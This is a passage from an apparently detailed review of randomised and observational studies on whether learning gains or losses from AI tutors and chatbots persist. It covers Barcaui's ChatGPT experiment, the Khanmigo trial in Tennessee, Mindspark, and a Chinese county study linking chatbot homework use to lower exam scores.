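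Oreopoulos and colleagues have clearer evidence on what happened during practice. After a mistake, pupils under the mastery rule were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right if they had the AI, though they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. The mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but on its own it did not raise scores a week later. Getting three in a row was a poor surrogate outcome, meaning an early measure used to predict a later one. A company that reported only how many pupils had "mastered" a topic would have greatly overstated the rule's benefit.

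This experiment can't produce a persistence rate, because fewer than half of the pupils reached the quiz at the end of the practice session. The AI's small effect after a week could be what remained of a larger effect, or the effect could have been that small all along.

### Forty-five days after preparing a talk with ChatGPT

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer to test learners. In this experiment, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, with 60 randomly assigned to use ChatGPT and 60 to work without it. Forty-five days later, Barcaui invited them to a session without telling them its purpose and gave them a 20-question multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.12.

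Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the control group. Walker and colleagues list the sample as 85, which leaves out the 29% who dropped out. The groups lost similar numbers, but different kinds of students may have left each one. Still, for the difference across all 120 to be zero, the missing ChatGPT users would have had to outscore the missing control students by about 27 percentage points, or more than 1.5 SD, which is hard to believe. A lead of 8 points is more plausible and would halve the effect.

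A bigger problem is that the experiment had no test at the end of the two weeks. Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster and draws a forgetting curve for each group, but both curves start at 100% by assumption. If the groups began at 80% and 69%, they forgot at the same speed, losing 11.5 points each. If both began at 80%, the ChatGPT users forgot about twice as much. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, so it is not evidence of delayed harm, which requires the gap between the groups to grow.

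The test may not have matched what students studied, either. Each student prepared one topic, but the questions covered all the topics. Students presented to groups of 8 to 10 classmates, so some answers may have depended on what they remembered of other people's talks. The paper also describes every student as having studied all the topics, so it is unclear how much of the test covered material that a student had worked on.

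A simpler explanation for the gap is study time. The ChatGPT users reported preparing for 3.2 hours on average, and the others for 5.8. Barcaui adjusted for this and still found a gap of 6.5 points. But the adjustment relies heavily on the statistical model, because it compares the groups at about 4.5 hours, which was unusually long for ChatGPT users and unusually short for the others. At least one of the published study-time figures must also be wrong, since the averages and standard deviations imply a t-statistic of about 10.8, while the paper reports 4.92.

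Barcaui did not monitor whether the control group avoided AI, and 62% of them were already frequent users of ChatGPT or similar tools. Secret use would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups, so it can't explain the result. But students in both groups could keep using ChatGPT for other courses during the 45-day follow-up, so the 45 days measure time since the assigned task ended, not necessarily time since students last used AI.

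The experiment is reasonable evidence that students allowed to use ChatGPT freely spend less time on an assignment and know less about the subject six weeks later. This may be the relevant comparison for a teacher deciding whether to allow ChatGPT, regardless of whether the chatbot's answers or the shorter working time caused the difference in knowledge.

### Seven weeks of practising with AI

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students in an American university statistics course. Every student first attempted questions on multiple regression with an AI agent that asked for more detail but gave no solutions, an approach called pretesting. They then received ordinary teaching materials and took a baseline test. Akgun and Toker randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of practising with the agent, in three sessions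 over the next seven weeks.

| Practice with the AI agent | Students | Adjusted final score |
|---|---|---|
| Quizzes adapted to earlier answers | 27 | 78.2 |
| The same quiz questions for everyone, without feedback | 28 | 74.6 |
| Students ask whatever they like | 34 | 67.3 |

Students who got adaptive quizzes scored 0.92 SD higher than those who directed their own sessions. Students who got fixed quizzes scored almost as high as the adaptive group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Since the fixed quizzes gave no feedback and didn't respond to the student, much of the benefit probably came from having to recall the material, which students could also have done with a paper quiz.

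Akgun and Toker's experiment doesn't answer the question in the paper's title, whether the gains from pretesting persisted, because it had no group without pretesting. All three groups also practised with AI, so the final scores can't show whether AI helped. Practice continued during the seven weeks, so the final test came less than seven weeks after the last use of AI, but the paper doesn't give the exact interval.

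Two details reduce confidence in the size of the effect. Students' baseline scores barely predicted their final scores, although the two tests were parallel versions of the same 14 questions. Scores on such similar tests usually correlate, so the tests may have been noisy measures. The researchers also excluded students who had incomplete data or hadn't followed the procedures, which left 89. If the groups started out equal in size, each of the quiz groups lost six or seven more students than the third group, and the students who stayed in those more demanding sessions may have been the more diligent ones.

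### The eight experiments together

| Experiment | Treatment duration | Follow-up horizon | Unassisted test | Learners tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish maths, open chatbot | Four 90-minute sessions | Same day | Maths exam | Nearly 1,000 in all | 17% below no AI |
| Turkish maths, guarded tutor | Four 90-minute sessions | Same day | Maths exam | As above | Level with no AI |
| Harvard physics | One lesson | Same day | Physics test | 194 | Above a live class |
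| English reading | Two passages | A few days | Comprehension and recall | 344 | Below note-taking |
| Learn Your Way | One lesson | 3 to 7 days | Neuroscience test | 58 | Above a digital textbook |
| Middlebury | 35 minutes | One week | Ten questions and an essay | 205 of 211 | 0.21 SD above no AI on the questions, p = 0.068 |
| NUMI | One class period | One week | Four maths questions | 6,327 of 6,997 | Level with the same software without AI |
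| Brazilian business students | Two weeks | 45 days | 20 questions | 85 of 120 | 0.68 SD below no AI |
| American statistics course | Seven weeks | Less than seven weeks | 14 questions | 89 | AI quizzes above free use of AI |

The gain after a week at Middlebury and the loss after six weeks in Brazil come from different experiments, so the table doesn't show how one effect changed over time. The Middlebury students all studied for about the same time, while the Brazilian students with ChatGPT studied for 45% less time than those without it. That difference alone might have turned a gain into a loss, even in a test on the day of the lesson. To measure how an effect changes over time, researchers would have to test the same two groups repeatedly.

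The percentages in the last column are also hard to compare. The Brazilian gap of 11 points is 16% of the control group's score, close to the 17% loss in Turkey, but the effects differ much more in SDs. Contractor and Reyes put the Turkish gap between the guarded tutor and the open chatbot at 0.18 SD. The guarded group scored about the same as the control group, so the open chatbot's harm in Turkey was roughly a quarter as large as the harm in Brazil.

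Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised experiments that gave people AI while they learned and then tested them without it. The average effect was 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is almost the same as the posttest effect of the hypothetical tutors A to D, so it is compatible with any of their four later patterns.

### What Stanford's reviewers found

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education, and noted that much of the research looked at short-term outcomes. By November, Walker and colleagues had added 32 papers, bringing the total to 52. They used a language model for a first screening of the new papers, then read 97 themselves. Of the 52 papers, 42 concern tools for students.

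The reviewers conclude that this evidence does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term learning gains. In a few experiments, gains lasted three days to a week, which the reviewers treat as short-term retention.

The total isn't a complete count of good experiments, because the review's tables omit the Harvard trial and the statistics course, and Walker and colleagues warn that they may miss articles published in journals. Their standard also concerns whether a comparison is causal, not whether it can reveal fadeout. For example, Barcaui's experiment met the standard with a single late test and no posttest.

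Some of the 52 papers cover trials that lasted a term or more, but the longest delay in the review's tables between studying with AI and a later test is 45 days, in Barcaui's study.

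## School trials of tutoring software and AI tutors

The short experiments tested learners within about seven weeks of studying with AI. School trials last much longer, but most of that time is treatment, not follow-up, because pupils are usually still using the software at the last test. Most of the evidence from a year after a programme ended comes from older software and human tutors.

### Tests a year after the programme ended

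In 2002–03 the Indian education charity Pratham had fourth-graders in randomly chosen schools in Vadodara use maths software. By the end of the school year, these children were 0.35 SD ahead of the control group in maths. Researchers tested both groups again a year later, when the children had stopped using the software. The lead had shrunk to 0.09 SD, a persistence rate of 27%. The confidence interval for the later effect runs from about zero to 0.18 SD, so anything from none to half of the original lead may have lasted.

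Pratham also hired local tutors who spent part of the school day teaching children who had fallen behind. In schools with these tutors, the average lead in maths fell from 0.37 SD to 0.05 SD, a persistence rate of 14%. The rates for tutors and software are too imprecise to rank, but the gains from human teaching did not clearly last better than those from software.

The control children were learning quickly. Their maths scores rose by about 0.8 SD during the programme year, so a lead of 0.35 SD was worth less than half a year of ordinary progress. The researchers suggested that the lead may also have shrunk because treated children forgot some of what they had learned, or because they had tried harder on the first test out of gratitude for the computers. If they did try harder, part of the 0.35 SD was never learning, and more than 27% of the real gain survived.

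Catch-up should be slower among older pupils, who learn less each year. ASSISTments is software that gives pupils feedback on their maths homework and reports the class's answers to teachers. In a trial in Maine, it raised seventh-graders' end-of-year scores by 0.18 SD, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments*. Social Programs That Work (2024), which reviews such trials, equates that gain to about 60% of a normal year's progress in maths.

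A larger trial in North Carolina randomly assigned 63 schools with 9,073 seventh-graders, but the pandemic prevented the posttest in spring 2020, so researchers used the pupils' scores at the end of eighth grade instead. By then the pupils had moved on to new topics and no longer used the software, as The Hechinger Report's *The value of one-size-fits-all math homework* explains. The pupils who had used it still scored 0.10 SD higher than the control group, according to WestEd's *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning*. On the state test, the difference was less than one point (535.13 against 534.33). The US government's What Works Clearinghouse, which rates education research, gave the follow-up its highest rating for design. The main result covers 5,991 pupils, about two-thirds of the original group.

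Dividing 0.10 by the 0.18 from Maine does not give a reliable persistence rate (it would be 56%), because the pupils were in different states and school closures interrupted the programme in North Carolina. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents' Achievement* reports that only 43% of the teachers using ASSISTments continued with it remotely. The missing posttest might have shown 0.10 SD, in which case nothing faded, or 0.30 SD, in which case two-thirds did. It might also have shown no effect, which would make the later result a sleeper effect. This uncertainty matters less to a school deciding whether to buy the software than it does to theory, since the school can judge the 0.10 SD directly.

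Fong, Chen-Gaddini and Huang (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Air Tutors Program*, found less encouraging results for human tutoring. They followed 926 pupils in Colorado and Texas who had received intensive maths tutoring in 2023–24. A year later, the tutored pupils scored 0.035 SD below similar pupils who had received none. Among those with at least 24 hours of tutoring, the difference was −0.012 SD. Neither result is distinguishable from zero, and the first makes a lasting gain of more than about 0.04 SD unlikely. That conclusion depends on the comparison group, because the researchers matched pupils on earlier scores and background rather than assigning tutoring at random.

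Fong and colleagues conclude that the programme's early gains did not persist, but those gains were on the districts' own benchmark tests, while the follow-up used state tests. The first state test results were negative for the tutored pupils as a whole and indistinguishable from zero for those with 24 hours of tutoring. Without an initial gain on the state tests, a persistence rate would be meaningless. The benchmark gains may have faded, or they may never have carried over to a broader test.

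| Programme | Effect at posttest (SD) | Effect about a year later (SD) | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths software, Vadodara | 0.35 | 0.09 | 27% |
| Human tutors, Vadodara (maths) | 0.37 | 0.05 | 14% |
| ASSISTments, North Carolina | Not measured | 0.10 | Unknown |
| Air Tutors, all pupils (state tests) | Negative | −0.035 | Not meaningful |

Only the Vadodara trial, whose children were about nine or ten years old, has a usable persistence rate. The rate for its software is close to the pooled rate of 28% for one to two years after posttest, and well below the pooled rate of 68% for the first 6 to 12 months.

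### Mindspark and a cancelled follow-up

Mindspark is Indian software that tests pupils and then teaches them maths and Hindi at the level they have reached, whatever grade they are in. In its first trial, published in 2019, pupils used it at after-school centres and gained 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi in four and a half months. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested a version that public schools could run during the school day. They randomly chose 40 of 80 schools in Rajasthan, and these 40 replaced a quarter to half of their weekly maths and Hindi lessons with Mindspark.

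| Time since the programme began | Effect on maths (SD) | Effect on Hindi (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 months | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 18 months | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 30 months | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The effects barely grew in the third year, although the pupils were still using the software. One reason is that the programme cut its staff, so three or four schools had to share an assistant to run their computer rooms, where each school had previously had its own. Use of the software fell by half at first, and the total for the year was about 15% lower than the year before.

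The other reason is that earlier gains were fading while the programme added new ones. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that the third year added 0.10 SD in maths. If all of the earlier 0.22 SD had lasted, the total would have been 0.32 SD. It was 0.24 SD, so 0.14 SD of the earlier gain, or 64%, had lasted. Their own estimate for the two subjects is that 60 to 70% of a gain lasts from one year to the next.

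The 0.10 SD figure is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a follow-up. It comes from a statistical model that compares pupils who had the same scores a year earlier, rather than from the randomisation alone. The pupils were also still practising, which may have kept older material fresh, so the rate could be lower after the software is taken away.

Rajasthan would have been an especially good place for a real follow-up, because the control group seemed unlikely to catch up. The average eighth-grader was at about a fourth-grade level in maths, while lessons followed the eighth-grade textbook. Muralidharan and Singh had planned to retest the pupils later, but schools closed for about 18 months soon after the third year of the programme. They decided the results would be too hard to interpret.

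In the trial, Mindspark had no detectable effect on the official exams in grades 5 and 8, probably because most of its exercises were too easy to prepare pupils for them. In the second year, more than 97% of the maths questions it gave eighth-graders were below their grade level. This result casts doubt on whether Mindspark could benefit pupils in the long run by opening up any opportunities that depend on those exams. Any lasting benefit would have to come from the knowledge pupils gained.

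### Why a long trial can't show persistence

A trial that runs for three years and then stops testing measures a mixture of new learning and what remains of earlier learning. Very different programmes can therefore produce the same result. In the invented example below, programme X adds 0.08 SD every year and nothing fades. Programme Y loses half of its accumulated effect each year, but adds more each year because teachers get better at running it.

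| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | One year after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: new gain | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| X: total effect | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Y: new gain | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Y: total effect | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

For programme Y, the second-year total is 0.04 (half of 0.08) plus 0.12, or 0.16, and the third-year total is 0.08 (half of 0.16) plus 0.16, or 0.24. Evaluators who tested pupils every year for three years would get identical results from X and Y. They could distinguish the two programmes only by withdrawing them and testing the pupils again.

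The researchers in India reasoned that if gains last, two years with one of Pratham's tutors should raise scores more than one year. In Mumbai, two years raised maths scores by 0.61 SD, against 0.40 SD for a single year in the same grade, which suggests that gains lasted. In Vadodara, two years raised them by 0.28 SD, slightly less than the 0.31 SD from a single year, which suggests fading. But riots had disrupted Vadodara's schools in the first year, so that comparison may reflect the riots more than any fading. The later test in Vadodara, after the tutors had gone, measured persistence more directly.

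### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

In the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each of the 18 schools for treatment, giving 28 treated and 25 control groups. During the daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, treated pupils practised on Khan Academy with a tutor that asked guiding questions and withheld answers.

Teachers in the control grades continued their usual remedial maths, which included other practice software in 14 of the 18 schools. The trial therefore compares a package that included the AI tutor with a mixture of ordinary alternatives.

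| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice per treated pupil | 5.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Share of terms that treated pupils spent in the sessions | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Effect of assignment, per school year (SD) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Implied effect of a full year's participation (SD) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Only the second year's assignment effect is statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimate for both years together is just short of significance.

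The trial's most favourable figure, 0.14 SD, adjusts for pupils who left the remedial sessions. By the final term, 40% of the pupils in the analysis had left, mostly because their scores had improved. The adjustment divides the second-year effect, 0.084 SD, by 0.61, the share of time that treated pupils spent in the sessions. This assumes that pupils' gains disappeared as soon as they left. If they kept some benefit, part of the 0.084 SD comes from them and 0.14 SD is too high.

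Oreopoulos and Low kept the leavers in the analysis because a programme that works moves more pupils past the threshold for leaving, and those are the pupils it helped most. When the researchers looked only at pupils still in the sessions, the treated group had started the term 0.09 SD behind the control group, although random assignment had made the full groups similar. The same problem rules out using the leavers as a follow-up group. Treated leavers would include some who reached the threshold only because of the programme, while control leavers had reached it without the programme.

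### How little pupils used the tutor

The gains look similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. A separate study of the same platform and test, without Khanmigo, found gains of about 0.005 SD an hour on average and 0.009 SD in classrooms that used the time efficiently. The AI tutor may have contributed, but the platform alone could explain the results. Unlike the NUMI experiment, the trial had no group using the same platform without the tutor.

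Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo helps explain why the tutor made so little visible difference. Of the 563 treated pupils with records in the second year, 96% sent it a message at least once. But the median pupil used it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
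| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Each pupil sent about 168 messages over the year, and on average only about 24 contained a question or some reasoning. Bare answers are not necessarily a bad sign, since a tutor that keeps asking questions will get short replies. Even so, this is a small amount of tutoring for a year-long programme.

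Such light use also makes the trial a weak test of harm. Pupils who seldom consult a tutor, and can't get answers from it when they do, have little chance to offload their thinking to it. If these pupils study just as well on their own in three years, that would not show that heavier use is safe.

Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages after the chat window began to open by default in January 2026. The effect was largest in the last of the five terms, at 0.07 SD, but the differences between terms could be due to chance. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the new version worked better, though it wasn't designed to compare the two versions.

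### What was left of the first year

The trial measured persistence once, across the summer between its two years. Pupils whose grade had been assigned to Khanmigo in the first year scored 0.005 SD higher the following autumn than those whose grade had not. This estimate suggests that the first-year effect, which was only 0.02 SD, faded almost completely. However, the confidence interval for the autumn difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.06 SD, so the gain could have vanished, lasted in full or tripled.

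The design also makes later follow-ups difficult. Oreopoulos and Low randomised grades rather than pupils, so a child in a treated sixth grade might move up into a control seventh grade. By the second year, a quarter of the control group had been in the programme the year before. A later comparison would have to track each pupil's history, and few pupils would have stayed in one group throughout. The eighth-graders who finished middle school in 2025 are an exception, because they left before the second year. But they had the programme only in its weaker first year, so there is little gain to trace.

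The researchers had registered Tennessee's annual state test as a second main outcome, but its results were not yet available when they published in August 2026. These results will help check the size of the effect, because Khan Academy chose pupils' exercises using their scores on the benchmark test, not the state test. They won't show whether the effect lasts unless the researchers keep collecting scores after pupils stop using the programme.

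### Growth from one year to the next

The effect in Tennessee rose from 0.02 SD in the first year to 0.08 SD in the second. This could be a delayed benefit, if pupils needed a year to learn how to learn from the tutor, but an effect can also rise without one. The effect of Pratham's maths software rose from 0.35 SD in one year to 0.47 SD in the next. Each figure comes from a different group of fourth-graders, and no child was in the programme long enough to show a delayed effect. If the rise was more than chance, Pratham and the schools had probably got better at running the programme.

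Better delivery is also the simplest explanation for the Tennessee results, because treated pupils practised for almost twice as long in the second year. At 0.007 SD per hour of practice, the extra time alone would raise the annual effect from about 0.04 to 0.08 SD. The two annual estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Pupils who were in the programme for both years gained less in the second year than pupils who were new to it, 0.09 SD against 0.22 SD. A delayed benefit should have made them gain more. Oreopoulos and Low treat this result as exploratory. The pupils who stayed in remedial maths for two years were a selected group, and some may have grown bored with the platform.

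The best evidence on delayed effects comes from pupils who had the programme in the first year only, because any extra progress they made in the second year came after they had stopped using it. They gained 0.06 SD more than pupils who had never had the programme, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.18 SD, which is consistent with either a modest delayed benefit or a small delayed harm.

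Schools can get worse at running a programme over time, as well as better. In Rajasthan, pupils gained less from Mindspark in its third year than in its second, but they also spent fewer hours on it, and each hour was associated with about as much learning as before. Without records of use, an evaluator might have concluded that the software stops working once pupils get used to it.

### Shorter trials of AI tutors

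In other school trials, AI tutors have produced larger effects than in Tennessee, usually over weeks or months. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi, describes one of the most detailed of these trials, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools during May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, while in others LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching, drafted them and a human tutor approved or edited each one. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged.

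After chatting with a tutor, 93% of LearnLM's pupils and 91% of the human tutors' pupils got the same question right, compared with 65% of pupils who got a hint. The tutored pupils' lead over the hint group was smaller on the first question of the next unit, which pupils attempted without help. LearnLM's pupils got it right 66% of the time, the human tutors' pupils 61% and the hint group 56%. The interval for LearnLM's lead over human tutors on that question runs from −1 to 12 percentage points, so that lead may not be real.

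The drop from the repeated question to the next unit is not fadeout, because the questions covered different topics. The platform randomly assigned each chat to LearnLM or a human tutor, so the same pupil could have had both. A test a year later could compare tutored pupils with those who got hints, but it couldn't separate the AI's effect from the human tutors'.

Four other trials took place in Africa and Taiwan. In Ghana, pupils had two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp, on top of their normal maths lessons. Their scores grew by about 0.36 SD more than those of pupils without it, though some of that gain may have come from the extra time spent on maths. Extra time may also explain part of the gain in a World Bank trial in Nigeria, in which secondary-school pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in an after-school English programme. The trial's headline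 effect of 0.31 SD comes from a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the control group had less reason to learn. The effect on English alone was 0.23 SD.

In Sierra Leone, pupils used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini meant to teach rather than just answer, and gained 0.258 SD over eight weeks. In Taiwan, two groups of students had an AI tutor, and the group for which software chose each student's next problem to suit their progress scored 0.15 SD higher. This is evidence for choosing problems that way, but it doesn't show whether having an AI tutor helped, because both groups had one.

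| Trial | Treatment duration | Comparison | Follow-up horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Up to two school years | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | About zero | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| LearnLM with Eedi, UK | Single chats during a two-month trial | Human tutors, or written hints | The next unit | 66% correct, against 61% and 56% |
| Rori, Ghana | Eight months | Normal maths lessons only | About zero | 0.36 SD |
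| Copilot, Nigeria | Six weeks | No after-school programme | About zero | 0.31 SD overall, 0.23 SD in English |
| Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | Pupils without it | About zero | 0.258 SD |
| Adaptive problem order, Taiwan | One course | The same AI tutor without it | About zero | 0.15 SD |

The number of such trials is growing fast. In their March 2026 review, Stanford researchers found no strong causal studies of AI tools for students in American schools. By November, Walker and colleagues had found five, not counting the Khanmigo trial, which appeared after their review's June cut-off.

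The older programmes allow only a rough forecast of how much Rori's effect would fade. Based on the line fitted to the pooled trials, an effect of 0.36 SD, like Rori's, would shrink to about 0.23 SD within a year. At the rate seen with the maths software in Vadodara, it would shrink to about 0.10 SD. The Vadodara programme is the closer match, since it and Rori both taught maths by computer in a lower-income country, but its rate comes from one trial and has a wide margin of error. A follow-up of the Ghanaian pupils could show which forecast is closer, provided the control schools had not started using Rori in the meantime.

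## Observing students who use AI over several years

The longest school trial of an AI tutor so far ran for two years. Researchers can cover a longer period by observing students who started using AI on their own. Two large studies from June 2026 did this, one in Chinese secondary schools and the other on an American maths platform. Both concern general AI tools that students used mostly for homework, not AI tutors assigned by a school, so they are weak evidence about software designed to teach.

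### Following one Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of all secondary pupils in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils whether they used generative AI and in which month they had started. Teachers had told them beforehand to look up the registration dates in their apps. Few pupils used AI in September 2022, when the data begin, but about 80% did by June 2025. Most used Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

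The bureau also supplied 30 months of school records. Pupils' own teachers set and mark monthly closed-book exams in every subject. Pupils do weekly homework on a digital platform that logs when they open and submit each assignment. They take the Zhongkao at the end of grade 9, which decides where they attend high school, and the Gaokao at the end of grade 12, which decides college admission.

Pupils who take up AI may differ from those who don't, so a simple comparison of their scores could mislead. Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in scores. It works as follows, with invented numbers on a scale where 100 is the average score of pupils not using AI:

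1. Pupils who started using AI in January averaged 101 in December and 83 in June, a change of −18.
2. Pupils who never used AI averaged 100 in December and 102 in June, a change of +2.
3. The estimated effect of starting in January is −18 − 2, or −20.
4. The researchers repeat this for every starting month and average the results.

The method compares each group with its own earlier score, which removes fixed differences between the groups, such as ability. The third step removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as an easy exam in June. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if the users' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the non-users' scores. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers could check earlier scores, and they found that the two groups had moved together. In the ten months before the users started using AI, the groups'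 average exam scores differed by only about 0.2%.

### Better homework and worse exams

| Outcome | Pupils | Effect of AI use | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% | +1.9 |
| Monthly exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% | −1.4 |
| High-school entrance exam | All users | −7% | about −0.4 |
| High-school entrance exam | Users for two years or more | −24% | −1.5 |
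| College entrance exam | All users | −7% | about −0.5 |
| College entrance exam | Users for two years or more | −18% | −1.3 |

Pupils also finished homework faster, in about 45 minutes per assignment instead of 64. The loss on monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils took time to learn how to hand their homework over to a chatbot, and that gaps in their knowledge built up as they did so for more of the course.

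Scores fell more for pupils who used AI more. Pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less scored 5% lower on monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more scored 30% lower. The drop was largest in social sciences, at 27%, and smallest in Chinese, at 9%. Scores fell 24% for the top third of pupils and 16% for the bottom third, so AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils.

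Homework times suggest that offloading was the cause. Pupils who didn't use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, while 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months spent less. These faster pupils got very high homework marks and very low exam marks. The other 19% took about as long as non-users and had small exam losses or none. Their homework marks were higher than non-users', so they were probably using AI for some of their homework.

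This last group doesn't prove that AI is harmless if pupils keep working, because pupils chose how long to spend, just as the Middlebury students chose whether to have ChatGPT write their essays. Strömberg and colleagues warn against a causal reading for this reason. They found that the 19% had average exam scores before using AI, so these weren't simply the strongest pupils. But these pupils may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to study with a chatbot.

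Almost nobody in the group worked unusually hard, either. Strömberg told the writer Benjamin Riley, for his essay *the 50 percent problem*, that only four pupils were still spending more than 65 minutes on an assignment after five months with AI. The data therefore can't show whether AI helps pupils who put in extra time with it.

### Why the entrance-exam loss arrives late

The loss on monthly exams reached full size within six months, but the loss on entrance exams took about two years. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run harm from AI. But they also explain that much of the delay comes from what the exams cover.

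A monthly exam tests recent lessons. Once a pupil has used AI for a few months, nearly everything on it dates from after they started. An entrance exam covers about three years of work, so for a recent starter most of it dates from before. Suppose AI lowers a pupil's score by 24% on material taught after they start using it, and has no effect on anything they learned earlier. For an exam that covers 36 months evenly:

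loss on the exam = 24% × months of AI use / 36

| Months of AI use before the exam | Share of the exam affected | Loss on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 4% |
| 12 | 33% | 8% |
| 24 | 67% | 16% |
| 36 | 100% | 24% |

In this example, AI harms each month's learning equally, but the pupil who started using it six months before the exam loses only 4%. The loss grows with longer use because more of the exam covers affected material, even if the pupil's ability to learn isn't getting worse. A short study could have found the full 24% loss by testing only what pupils had just been taught.

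Benefits can appear late for the same reason. If an AI tutor raised scores on newly taught material by 6%, an exam covering three years of material would show a gain of 1% after six months and 6% after three years. A small trial would probably miss the 1% gain, and its evaluators might later mistake the 6% gain for a sleeper effect.

The content of the exam can't explain everything, because by this arithmetic a pupil's loss on the entrance exam should never exceed the loss on recent material, which the monthly exams measure. Yet among ninth-graders who had used AI for at least two years, the loss was 21% on the monthly exam in June 2025 and 24% on the entrance exam. For twelfth-graders, the figures were 14% and 18%. These differences may be chance, but they could also arise if pupils revised older topics with AI, or if a gap in one topic loses them marks on entrance exam questions, which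 often combine several topics.

A better test would sort the entrance-exam questions by when pupils learned the material. If AI users did worse only on material they learned after they started using AI, the delay would come from the exam. If they also did worse on topics they had mastered before then, the harm would have spread to what they already knew.

The study doesn't show any pupil's entrance-exam loss growing, either. Each pupil took the exam once after starting to use AI, so the two-year build-up comes from comparing different pupils with different lengths of use. The monthly exams tested the same pupils repeatedly, and on those exams the loss eventually shrank. Pupils who said they had started in October 2022 were about 25% behind in early 2023 but about 16% behind in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting.

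The two years also measure time since pupils started using AI, not time since they stopped. Strömberg and colleagues count pupils as users from the month they started, and have no record of anyone stopping. Most were presumably still using AI when they took the exams, so the results can't show whether pupils recover after they stop.

### Did AI cause the losses?

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes describes the study as careful and rigorous but calls the 1.4 SD loss on monthly exams "extraordinarily large". A loss of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. It is more than four times the 0.31 SD gain in the Nigerian trial of Copilot.

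Strömberg and colleagues reply that the figure looks large partly because they averaged each pupil's scores over seven to nine subjects. Strong and weak subjects cancel out, so these averages vary less between pupils than single-subject scores, and dividing by a smaller SD gives a larger effect. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 SD. They add that a 20% fall is close to the 17% fall among students with the open chatbot in the Turkish experiment.

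In standard deviations, though, the Turkish loss was only about 0.18, so the Chinese loss in maths was almost five times as large. A difference of that size is possible, since the Turkish students had four sessions with the chatbot and the Chinese pupils had months.

The 1.4 SD figure may understate the loss. It is consistent with an SD of 14.7 points across all pupils and months, which includes the extra spread that AI use created. In September 2022, the SD was only about 10 to 11 points among the pupils with records that far back. Measured against that SD, the loss is 1.8 to 2 SD.

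The change in study time was small by comparison. Pupils spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, or 5 to 6% of their total study time including lessons. The researchers argue that homework is unusually valuable practice, and that pupils who hand it to a chatbot probably do the same with other schoolwork. Both points are reasonable, but the researchers have no data on other schoolwork.

#### Starting dates

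*Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists the reliance on self-reported AI use among the study's limitations. Some pupils had to recall a date almost three years back, and the researchers couldn't see whether they had really checked their apps. Strömberg and colleagues considered two kinds of error in the dates. If the dates were too late, pupils' scores would have started falling before the reported date, which didn't happen. If the dates were too early, the loss would only seem to build up more slowly.

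A third kind of error would pass both checks. A pupil who can't remember when they started using AI might give the date their marks began to fall. Their scores would then be level before the reported date and lower afterwards, whatever caused the fall.

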